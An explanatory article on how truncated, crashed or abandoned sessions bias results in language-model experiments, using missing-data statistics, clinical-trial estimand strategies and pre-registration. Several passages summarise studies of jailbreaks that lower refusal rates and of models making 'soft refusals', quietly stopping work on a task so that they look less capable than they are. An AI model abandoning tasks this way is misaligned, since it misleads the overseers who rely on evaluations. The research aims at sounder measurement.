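# Incomplete and truncated sessions in language model experiments: how missing turns bias what transcripts seem to show

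## How sessions end early and why dropping them can mislead

Most experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, involve running a model many times and counting how often it does something, such as refusing a request or finishing a programming task. The result is a fraction whose denominator should be the number of runs the researcher started. The denominator is often smaller because some runs hit a limit or crash, and people preparing the data commonly drop runs that did not reach the end.

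Whether dropping incomplete runs matters depends on why they broke off. If a power cut ended a tenth of the runs, the rest are a slightly smaller version of the same experiment. If runs tended to break off when the model showed the behavior under study, the remaining runs understate how often it occurs, and this can't be detected from those runs alone. Statisticians call this the problem of missing data. They studied it largely in surveys where respondents skip questions and medical trials where patients drop out, and their main ideas apply to language models almost unchanged.

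### Sessions, turns and transcripts

A session is one run of a model from its first input to its last output. The model may be talking with someone or working as an agent, acting in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A turn is one message or action by one party within a session, but some software counts turns differently. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a turn is one generation by the model, and according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, one turn often produces several messages. An Inspect limit of 300 turns therefore allows well over 300 messages.

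The transcript is the written record of the session. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "transcript" for the sequence of inputs and outputs, and "log" for the whole collection of records, including timestamps, token counts and error codes. The distinction is useful because the reason a session ended is often recorded in the log but not in the transcript.

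A truncated session stopped before its planned end, so its later turns never happened. An incomplete transcript lacks turns that did happen and that may be recoverable. A single crash can cause both. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, when the process running a set of tests dies, sessions still under way stop where they were, and finished sessions that Inspect had not yet written to the log file are missing from it. Inspect keeps a second copy of the unwritten sessions for three days, so a researcher can recover them within that time.

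Text can also be lost after a session is recorded, before it reaches the reader. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how misleading early evidence affects agents that look things up, and used other models to grade the answers. An audit showed that the graders had seen only the first 2,000 characters of some answers, although the sessions were complete. Regrading the 342 affected records, out of 40,948 in total, changed 35 of their grades, or about 10%.

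### What cuts a session short

The usual causes, with an example of each:

- Token limit: the response reaches the cap on its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), as 185 of 8,640 did in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how models reason about preferences.
- Turn limit: a dialogue reaches its tenth turn, the most that *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) allowed in its safety tests, with nothing yet gone wrong.
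- Time limit: an agent starts a command that never finishes, and its fifteen minutes run out.
- Crash: the computer running the experiment runs out of memory.
- Provider error: the company that hosts the model rejects a request because too many are arriving.
- Safety filter: a program that screens for dangerous content stops the response partway.
- The model leaving: an agent stops working on its task without explanation, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call a soft refusal.
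- A human user leaving: a volunteer gets bored in the third of five conversations and closes the browser.
- The experimenter stopping: a researcher notices that a few sessions have hung and kills them from the keyboard.

A rule that ends sessions early can bias results even when it applies to every session. The token limit is the clearest example, because it cuts off only long sessions, and how long a model goes on is part of how it behaves. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another. It capped each response at 5,000 tokens to contain the rare ones that fall into repeating themselves. The cap cut off 2,194 of 495,936 responses, or 0.44%. But on the basic set of requests, it cut off 5.37% of the Swahili responses and 0.14% of the English ones, and for one model, Amazon's nova-2-lite, it cut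 off 85% of the Swahili responses.

The label on a session that ended early can hide why it ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the documentation for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists separate codes for responses that reached their token limit, filled the context window (the most text the model can handle at once) or were stopped by a safety classifier. All three arrive as successful responses, whereas an overloaded server produces a failed request. A researcher who discards "errors" therefore removes only the failed requests. Inspect's logs also store errors and limits that halt a session in separate fields, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. Published counts are often coarser. Martorell and colleagues count responses that hit the cap separately, but give a single figure, 2,879, for those cut short by a provider error or a content filter. That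 figure combines failures that have little to do with what the model was writing, such as an overloaded server, with content filter stops, which happen because of it.

### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data according to what their chance of being missing depends on. For a session, Y is the outcome (1 if the behaviour occurred, 0 if not), R is completion (1 if the session ran to its end, 0 if not), and X is whatever the researcher recorded about every session, such as the model, the language or the experimental condition.

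Data are missing completely at random when completion depends on neither the outcome nor anything recorded:

P(R=1 | Y, X) = P(R=1)

*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) put fifteen short cases with no single right answer to sixteen models at once, and in 40 of its 450 runs one model was absent. MiniMax M3 accounted for 38 of these gaps, all in one unbroken stretch of the run sequence, which suggests a problem at a provider rather than anything in the cases. Even so, fourteen of the gaps fell on one case and eight cases had none, so an average of MiniMax M3's answers over all the runs would slightly underweight the cases that were running during that stretch.

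Data are missing at random, a poor name, when completion may depend on X but has no further connection with Y once X is known:

P(R=1 | Y, X) = P(R=1 | X)

Ratings can be lost very unevenly and still count as missing at random. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models with political personas to rate their agreement on various issues. In one part of the study, Google's Gemini often gave no usable rating, and it failed more often with conservative personas (47%) than with liberal ones. If the lost ratings within each persona would have looked like the recorded ones, the loss is at random given the persona, and a comparison that treats each persona separately is safe. There is some reason to doubt that here, because most of the missing responses were general overviews of the issue with no rating, and a model may fail to give a rating on just those prompts where its rating would have been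 unusual. The study left Gemini out of the affected analyses.

Everything else is missing not at random, also called informative loss. Among sessions with the same X, the chance of completion still depends on Y. For example, an agent might delete files its instructions put off limits, including one its own environment needs, and so crash the session. The behaviour the researcher wants to count has then caused the crash.

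Informative loss is suspected more often than it is proven, because the outcome of a lost session is usually unknown. Xiao and Yu had this problem with one of their ten models, Anthropic's Fable 5, which sometimes returned an empty response. In their test of whether a user's wrong hypothesis misleads the agent, 137 of 200 Fable 5 sessions were usable without the hypothesis and 169 of 200 with it. This difference doesn't by itself show informative loss, because each session's condition is on record. But Xiao and Yu thought the empty responses might be correlated with hedging, a reluctance to commit to an answer, which affects the grades. They made no claim about Fable 5 on that test.

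*PowerBench* allows a rare comparison of truncated and untruncated responses, because the model that labelled refusals graded both. Among power-shifting requests in Swahili, it counted 56% of the truncated responses as refusals and 17% of the others. In English the figures were 59% and 14%, with only 17 truncated responses, and in Chinese they were 10% and 14%. Part of the Swahili gap may reflect which models reached the token cap rather than informative loss, since two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili responses. The grading rule matters too, because it counts a response that fails to engage with the request as a refusal, and that could include a response stuck in a loop even if the model never declined.

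### Censoring, and truncation in the statistician's sense

In studies of how long something takes to happen, statisticians call an observation censored when the researcher knows only that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped. *SaFeR-Steer* defines failure as the first turn whose safety score falls below a threshold, and it treats a dialogue that is still safe at the ten-turn limit as right-censored. Such a dialogue still gives partial information, because any failure would have come after turn ten.

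Truncation, in the statistical sense, is worse than censoring because cases past some point never enter the data, and the analyst does not know how many there were. The term is confusing here because a truncated session that stays in the data set is a censored observation. It becomes a case of statistical truncation only if it is deleted.

Suppose 100 dialogues run for at most ten turns, and 60 fail while 40 are still safe at the end. The full data show that 60% failed within ten turns. If researchers drop the 40 safe dialogues as unfinished, all the remaining dialogues are failures, and a reader can't tell that there were any others.

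Some early endings are failures rather than censoring. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested how long models can keep following instructions that pile up over a conversation, and each dialogue ended when the model had used up the simulated user's limited patience. Half of the strongest models' dialogues had ended by around turn 15, and half of the other models' by around turn 10. Averaging the quality of the dialogues still going at turn 20 would therefore cover only a minority that had lasted that long by doing well. Survival methods, the statistical tools for such data, can make proper use of censored cases, but in their ordinary form they assume that the cut-off is unrelated to how close the model was to failing. A ten-turn limit fixed in advance meets that assumption, but a token limit may not if models ramble before they fail.

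### How large the error is

Complete-case analysis drops every session that did not run to its end. It is appealing partly because it requires no decisions. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as an ordinary step in preparing logs and do it with a one-line filter in their worked example, though they add that the right treatment depends on the goals of the analysis. By default, Inspect excludes sessions that end in an error from its accuracy figures, as UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains. Studies with human participants often drop people who don't finish. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), which studied how people perceive gender in conversations with language models, kept only participants who completed all five rounds.

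The size of the resulting error follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

Cov(Y, R) = E[YR] − E[Y] · P(R=1)

Here E stands for the average over all sessions started. The product YR is zero for every session that broke off, so its average is the completed sessions' average scaled down by the share that completed:

E[YR] = E[Y | R=1] · P(R=1)

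Putting the second line into the first and dividing by P(R=1) gives

E[Y | R=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R=1)

The left side is the error, which is the rate among completed sessions minus the true rate. If completion is unrelated to the behaviour, the covariance is zero and dropping even half the sessions only makes the estimate less precise. If sessions that show the behaviour complete less often, the covariance is negative and the rate among completed sessions is too low.

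An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison. The model shows some behaviour in 20% of sessions in each of two conditions. In condition A, 40% of sessions with the behaviour break off, compared with 5% of the others. In condition B, every session has a 5% chance of breaking off, whatever the model does.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
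| With the behaviour | 200 | 200 |
| With the behaviour, completed | 120 | 190 |
| Without the behaviour | 800 | 800 |
| Without the behaviour, completed | 760 | 760 |
| All completed sessions | 880 | 950 |
| Rate among completed sessions | 13.6% | 20.0% |

For condition A the covariance is 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.88 = −0.056, and dividing by 0.88 gives −0.064, which is the drop from 20% to 13.6%. The model behaves the same way in both conditions, but a researcher who looks only at completed sessions will find a 6.4-point effect and may well try to explain it as a real difference.

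Running more sessions does not shrink this error, because the formula does not include the number of sessions. It only narrows the confidence interval. With 100 sessions per condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 6.4-point difference runs from about −4 to +17, so a careful researcher would not claim an effect. With 10,000 per condition, it runs from 5.3 to 7.4, and the same researcher would report a firm effect.

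Rerunning broken sessions until they finish restores the count but does not remove the bias either. If each rerun is a fresh draw from the same process, condition A ends up with 1,000 completed sessions out of 1,000 and still shows about 13.6%, because the procedure keeps only sessions that finish. UK AISI warns of a related problem with Inspect's retry option. Inputs that trigger a bug get extra attempts, which can raise their chance of success, so UK AISI advises checking whether retried sessions have different results from the rest.

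Good records can remove part of the error. The covariance splits in two:

Cov(Y, R) = E[Cov(Y, R | X)] + Cov(E[Y | X], E[R | X])

The second term comes from uneven completion across recorded groups, as when one language loses far more responses than another and also has a different refusal rate. When data are missing at random, this is the only term left, and a researcher can correct for it by restoring each group's original weight. The first term, informative loss, comes from differences between completed and lost sessions that match on everything recorded, and a researcher cannot detect it from the completed sessions alone.

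There is a ceiling on the damage, though. The same error can also take this form:

E[Y | R=1] − E[Y] = P(R=0) · (E[Y | R=1] − E[Y | R=0])

For a yes-or-no outcome, the difference in rates between lost and kept sessions cannot exceed 1, so the error cannot exceed the share of sessions lost. Condition A lost 12% of its sessions, and two thirds of those showed the behaviour, so dropping them caused an error of 6.4 points out of a possible 12. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, 2.14% of responses were truncated, so dropping them could not have moved the accuracy by more than 2.14 points. When Martorell and colleagues deleted the truncated responses to Swahili requests in which the user takes power from someone else, the refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, from 26.6% to 25.4%. If the cap truncated responses to those requests about as often as responses to Swahili requests in general, the formula gives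 a refusal rate of about 48% among the deleted responses, nearly double the rate among the rest.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents adopt a wrong answer more often when the document supporting it comes first in the search results. Fable 5 adopted the wrong answer 9.6 percentage points more often in that case, counting only pairs in which both sessions were usable. But a larger share of its sessions was missing, 40 of 200 in one condition and 34 of 200 in the other. If all the missing sessions had gone the least favourable way, the difference would have been −8.5 percentage points.

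## Deciding what an early ending counts as

The worst case for Fable 5 assumes that every empty response stands for an answer nobody saw. But there may never have been an answer, in which case the agent did not adopt a wrong one. The two readings give different adoption rates from the same sessions, and no formula for missing data can show which reading is correct.

### Lost turns and turns that never happened

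When a transcript is incomplete, the missing turns took place, and the researcher just doesn't know what they contained. If the model ended a session planned for ten turns at turn five, turns six to ten never happened. A researcher can still ask what the model would have done in them, but that question is about a different session, in which the model continued.

Drug trials run into the same difficulty when patients stop taking a drug, switch to another or die. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, addressed it in a 2019 guideline, which FDA published in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The guideline calls such an occurrence an intercurrent event, meaning something that happens after treatment begins and affects either what the later measurements mean or whether they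 exist. A blood pressure reading due a month later is missing if the patient has merely dropped out of the study, but the guideline does not generally regard it as missing if the patient has died, because there is then no blood pressure to measure.

The remedy is to define the target quantity so that it specifies how early endings are treated. For an experiment on a language model, the definition would name the model and its setup, the set of prompts, what the researcher scores in each session, how the scores combine into one figure, and how each kind of early ending affects a score. This definition determines which data are missing. If the target covers ten full turns, the researcher is missing turns six to ten of the abandoned session, but those turns are irrelevant if the target covers only the model's conduct up to the moment it left.

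If a server outage ends a session at turn five, turns six to ten are best treated as missing data, even though they never happened. The experiment is not about outages, and without one the session would have continued. The FDA treats the nearest medical equivalent, a trial that closes before a patient reaches an outcome, as a missing-data problem.

### Five strategies from clinical trials

The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and a trial may use different ones for different events.

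A treatment policy strategy uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred. In a painkiller trial, the pain score at week twelve counts even if the patient started taking another drug at week four. The strategy works for a session that is interrupted but later finishes, as when the connection drops and the software reconnects. The researcher then scores the finished session as usual. It also works when an outcome exists however the session stopped, as when a grader runs its tests on whatever code the agent left. It cannot work for the later turns of a dialogue that stopped at turn five, just as the FDA rules it out for measurements after death.

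With a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the outcome would have been without the event. The FDA wants researchers to specify the imagined scenario, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none was available or that the patient didn't need any. "If the session had not hit its token limit" is ambiguous in the same way, since the limit might have been higher or the model more concise. Language model researchers have an advantage over those who run clinical trials, because they can often create the imagined scenario by raising the limit and running the session again.

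A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A patient who stops taking a drug because of its toxicity counts as a treatment failure, and an agent that runs out of time counts as not having solved the task. The researcher doesn't have to guess what happened after the event, but the resulting score may be hard to interpret. The FDA suggests, for example, that death may need a different score from stopping because of a side effect. A quality scale that gives zero to both a timeout and a dangerous answer is hard to interpret for the same reason.

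A while-on-treatment strategy counts only what happened before the event, such as whether the model insulted the user while the conversation lasted. But a condition that makes the model leave sooner also gives it less time to insult the user. The FDA therefore asks for information on how soon the event occurred, in addition to the main result.

The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to carry out. It restricts the comparison to a group defined by what would happen to its members, such as patients who could tolerate the new drug if they received it. For sessions, that might mean comparing two system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) only on requests where the session would finish under both. Complete-case analysis doesn't do this, because the sessions that finish under one prompt may be of a different kind from those that finish under the other. FDA calls the equivalent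 comparison of patients "very difficult to justify". A researcher can get closer by running every request fifty times under each prompt and keeping the requests that nearly always finish under both, but the result then covers only requests whose sessions rarely end early.

Even in medicine, statisticians are still working out the framework. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) collected topics in the guideline that still need clarification six years after it appeared.

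### One set of sessions, four harm rates

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A simulated user tries to get harmful help from a model in 100 conversations of up to ten turns, and the model has a tool for leaving. Seventy conversations run to the end, and the model gives harmful help in 14 of them. It leaves the other 30 early, after giving harmful help in 3 of them. The researcher then removes the tool and restarts the 27 conversations that the model left without giving harmful help, each from the point where it left. The model gives harmful help in 12 of these by turn ten.

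| What counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, completed sessions only | 14 / 70 | 20% |
| Harmful help before the session ended (while on treatment) | (14 + 3) / 100 | 17% |
| Harmful help if the model could not leave (hypothetical) | (14 + 3 + 12) / 100 | 29% |
| Harmful help or an early departure (composite) | (14 + 30) / 100 | 44% |

A company whose product includes the leaving tool would want the 17%, and one that plans to release the model without the tool would want the 29%. A customer-service firm that also counts an abandoned conversation as a bad outcome would want the 44%. It is hard to think of a use for the 20%, which is the harm rate in only the conversations the model did not leave. There is no treatment policy figure because the conversations ended when the model left, and a principal stratum figure would need a second condition for comparison.

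A researcher who sees all four figures before choosing can pick the most convenient one, so the choice belongs in a plan written before the first run.

### When the model leaves

Some models in public use can end a conversation themselves. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for this in 2025, to use only as a last resort. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, measured how often models take such an option. The model could call a tool, write a set phrase, or answer a question, inserted after its response, about whether it would rather switch to a new conversation. They took real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots from two public collections and had three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) respond to each user message in turn. Between 0.28% and 32% of conversations contained an exit, depending on the model and the method.

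Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, for two reasons. Models left more often when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a different model, which may have inflated the rates by up to four times. Models also sometimes misunderstood the inserted question. If a user had been asking for translations, for instance, the model tended to treat the question as one more text to translate. Such errors made up 22% of the exits they checked for one model, Qwen2.5-7B (1,852 of 8,319). Allowing for both problems, they estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

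These percentages depend on how exits are counted. Ensign and colleagues counted conversations with at least one exit rather than messages that led to one, because a real exit would have ended the conversation the first time. In their experiment, exits did not end the conversation, and the instructions told the models so. The later turns can therefore still be scored, but the rates describe a choice without consequences, and models might choose differently if exiting did end the conversation.

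Ensign and colleagues tested several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) on two Qwen models, using 1,630 single requests, most of them harmful. The most important result for anyone measuring harm is that jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate, as intended, but tended to raise the exit rate. The models left without refusing in 0–2% of cases without a jailbreak and in up to 34% with one.

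The 34% is a rough estimate, because a model that leaves by calling the tool or writing the phrase may produce nothing else to classify as a refusal or as compliance. Ensign and colleagues therefore collected separate responses with no exit on offer and, for each prompt, multiplied the share that were not refusals by the exit rate. This hypothetical strategy assumes that refusing and leaving are unrelated for any given prompt. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, the product is 25%, but the true share of runs that end in an exit without a refusal could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

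Dropping the sessions a model leaves can raise or lower the measured harm rate. The rate rises if the model leaves instead of answering, because the dropped sessions are harmless, and falls if the model gives a harmful answer and then leaves. Jailbreaks could make leaving after a harmful answer common. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and leaves after 1 of those 20 and after 4 of its refusals. With a jailbreak it complies with 60 of 100, and leaves after 30 of those 60 and after 5 of its refusals. The jailbreak raises compliance by 40 points, but if the sessions the model left are dropped, compliance appears to rise by only 26 points, from 20% (19 of 95) to 46% (30 of 65).

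### When the environment stops the run

Crashes can be hard to interpret too, because whether the computer is at fault can depend on how the agent works. Anthropic's engineers found this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each run takes place in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that the engineers' scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Their system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, while the leaderboard's system tolerated brief excesses.

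They then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. Across that range, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended resources, however, errors fell to 2.1% with no detectable change in the success rate (p = 0.40).

That p-value is not strong evidence by itself, because even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, the score would have risen by only 3.7 points, and scores across these settings varied by nearly 2. Better evidence is Anthropic's observation that most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a correct solution. If so, scoring crashes as failures gives roughly the same result as a system with fewer crashes would, while dropping them overstates the model's success rate. For example, if 50%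 of all runs succeed and 5.8% crash, the success rate among runs that did not crash is 53%.

The pattern changed beyond three times the recommended resources, where errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the gain to agents using methods that had not been available to them before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. With a tight memory limit, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay well below the limit.

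So a crash from lack of memory can come from a momentary spike that has little to do with the model, or from the model's usual way of working. The second kind counts as a failure if the experiment measures success within a stated amount of memory. To measure what the agent could do with ample memory, researchers have to run it on a machine that has enough. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allowance and a higher limit at which the container is killed, close enough together that scores at the two are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended resources. Other benchmarks may be less sensitive. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

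Kirgis and colleagues make the same distinction for token budgets. A budget that stops agents partway is a flaw in a benchmark meant to measure how good agents are at cyberattacks in general. If the benchmark instead measures one model with particular software and a particular budget, the stop is part of what it measures, and whether the result applies to other settings is an open question. It may not apply widely. They cite a study in which performance on simulated cyberattacks kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million.

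### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, newspapers covered a dispute that was partly about how to count unfinished answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to list every move, and each response was limited to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to near zero at around eight or nine disks, and near that point the models also began to write less working. Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

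In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the scoring counted models that declined to write out a solution as unable to solve the puzzle. In someone else's replication, a model had stopped partway through its list with the remark "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that expects the full list marks this wrong, even if the model could have continued correctly.

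Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 8 disks takes about 2,600 tokens. A list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 and still fits, while one for 13 takes about 82,000 and does not. Lawsen argues that the models stop early on their own, perhaps because they misjudge how much room they have. As a test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

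However, the program test measures whether a model knows the procedure, not whether it can carry it out for 255 moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had tested execution more directly by putting the algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In a revised version of their study, they also reported that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks, and within roughly the first 100 of the 1,023 moves needed with 10 disks. An illegal move at move 40 is a mistake even if the model might later have cut its answer short because of length. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the limit could have mattered.

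Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that followed the requested format, which included the sequence of moves. A response with thirty correct moves and then a note that the pattern continues might pass this filter and count as a failure, or it might be excluded. Lawsen's objection applies only if such responses passed. If they were excluded, the accuracy figures describe only the models' attempts at a full list.

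The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly stopped and called it impossible would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too, but noted that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

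Later tests removed most of the reason to stop early. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request continuing from the last. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, most runs went back and forth indefinitely without an illegal move. Such runs end only when something stops them, and there is little reason not to count them as failures. On River Crossing, by contrast, the model was given only solvable puzzles and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

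*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested puzzles of up to eight disks with a budget of 30,000 tokens, less than half the original budget, and none of its responses reached the limit. *BeyondBench* (2025) examined a seven-disk case and attributed the failure to reasoning models losing track of where the disks were.

Together, these results make the token limit a poor explanation for the collapse at eight disks. Deliberate stopping is harder to rule out for the original responses, but it can't account for wrong moves early in a list or for failures when the model had only a few moves to write. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran one model only ten times at each size, so their result is imprecise. All of these findings concern models from 2025.

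Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that the total number of tokens per run dropped above eight disks. This doesn't by itself show that the model was giving up, because a run that goes wrong at its first step uses few tokens regardless of effort. They therefore relied on the average number of tokens per request, which also fell once the model could no longer solve the puzzle.

### Refusals scored as failures

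In a test of ability, a refusal usually gets the same score as a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues report that, for this reason, researchers at UK AISI underestimated what models could do in a cybersecurity test. Some models ended the test abruptly (a "hard refusal"), and others made soft refusals. Soft refusals are more troublesome because the score makes them look like inability, and only someone who reads the transcript will see that the model stopped trying.

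Scoring refusals as failures is right for measuring what users will get, because someone whose legitimate request is refused is no better off than if the model had tried and failed. It is wrong for measuring what the model can do, especially when the ability is dangerous, because an attacker may find a way past the refusal. In a test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, a refusal counts as a success.

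Leaving out refusals can also misstate a model's ability. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 10. Its success rate is 40% for users and 50% on the tasks it attempted. It might have been able to solve anywhere from none to all of the tasks it refused, so its ability is between 40% and 60%. The 50% figure is correct only if the refused tasks were about as hard for it as the others, which is doubtful if it tends to refuse the more serious attacks.

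A better approach is to rerun the refused tasks with wording less likely to prompt a refusal, or with a version of the model altered to refuse less. The researcher still has to check how the new sessions end. Ensign and colleagues tested three versions of one Qwen model that others had altered to suppress refusals. Refusals fell, but under some of the exit methods, the share of cases in which the model left without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%.

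## Writing the inclusion rule before the first run

Pre-registration guards against researchers quietly changing their plan after the first run. Before collecting data, they deposit their hypothesis, inclusion rule and planned analysis in a public registry that records the date. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials. Psychologists adopted the practice during the 2010s, when a large project repeated published experiments and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals.

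### How a choice of rules produces false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that a little freedom in how data are collected and analyzed can make it much easier to find an effect that isn't there. They simulated thousands of experiments comparing groups of 20 random numbers, so any difference was due to chance. A single test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the researcher may add ten observations to each group when the first test is not significant, the rate rises to 7.7%. If there are three groups and the researcher may leave one out, it is 12.6%. Combining four freedoms of this kind raises it to 60.7%. They did not simulate excluding participants, or deciding late that early data were only a pilot, so they thought even 60.7% might be too low.

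Researchers can do all of this honestly. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that the cut-off for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from one second to five seconds, and none of the cut-offs was clearly wrong.

Trying several inclusion rules raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher runs a test at the 5% level under each of four rules: dropping truncated sessions, scoring them as failures, dropping refusals, and dropping sessions of fewer than three turns. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Because the tests use largely the same sessions, they are not independent, and the real figure is usually lower, though still above 5%.

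That calculation assumes each rule is sound on its own. Pre-registration stops researchers from searching among rules, but it doesn't fix a bad rule, such as the one that gave an estimate of 13.6% when the true figure was 20%.

Researchers have more choices to make in experiments on language models than in most others, and trying each option takes little time or money. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists retry policies and the handling of refusals among these choices. Vaccaro measured anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment that varied the model, the wording, the question and whether outliers were kept, among other things. The results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. Some of that spread is real, since the nine models need not behave alike, but a researcher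 who reported only a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

### What goes into the plan

A plan has to define when a session counts as started, because failures before that point leave no gap in the data. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a test of an autonomous research system, counts a run as started once the start message is sent. Every started run appears in the results, and nobody may exclude or repeat one after seeing how it went. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, a protocol for an experiment with no results yet, allow a replacement only if the failure came before the software began handling the content of the request. A connection dropped at that stage can be replaced because the failure can't depend on the prompt, but a request rejected because its prompt is too long stays in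 as a failure.

The plan should show how the number of sessions was calculated, so that a reader can recompute it. Zhu and Wang's 47,520 runs, for example, are 240 problems times three models, three token budgets and 22 combinations of languages. The plan should also state the limits on turns, tokens and time because, as Vaccaro points out, allowing more thinking in one condition than in another can produce the expected result.

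Every possible ending then needs a score. Zhu and Wang list twelve, including timeouts, crashes and cancellation by the operator, with an order of precedence for runs that fit more than one. A correct answer counts as a success, and the other eleven endings stay in the denominator as failures. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a pre-registered comparison of hand-written instructions with prompts found by automated search, likewise scores an unreadable answer as wrong instead of dropping it.

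That works for tests of ability, but studies of misbehaviour may need a different rule for each behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) keeps refusals in the denominator when refusing is the good outcome. It excludes them when the grader has to compare an answer with a reference, because a refusal contains no answer to compare.

The plan should also name a loss rate at which the run no longer counts. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered a rule that treated a model as unusable if more than half its outputs were invalid. That limit is generous, because losses just under it could shift a rate by almost 50 percentage points. Void runs also have to stay on record, or researchers could quietly void the ones they dislike. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes a register of every exclusion.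 One entry covers 385 attempts from a day when two copies of the program wrote to the same folder. The whole day's run was void, but its files are archived.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the main analysis under other reasonable rules to show how much the chosen rule affects the result. Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who removes observations to also report the result with them left in. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), lifting all exclusions based on the simulated user changed no system's completion or trust rate by more than 0.8 points. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares its ranking of models under 15 combinations of grading thresholds.

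Pilot sessions help researchers set limits and find bugs, but they may be tempted to count the ones that went well. Zhu and Wang plan a pilot on separate problems and allow it to set the token budgets, but not the choice of models, languages or hypotheses. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* registered five runs and excluded its pilot, but changed the plan to include the pilot once three of the results were known. The paper disclosed the change, which may have been harmless, but a reader can't rule out that those results influenced the decision.

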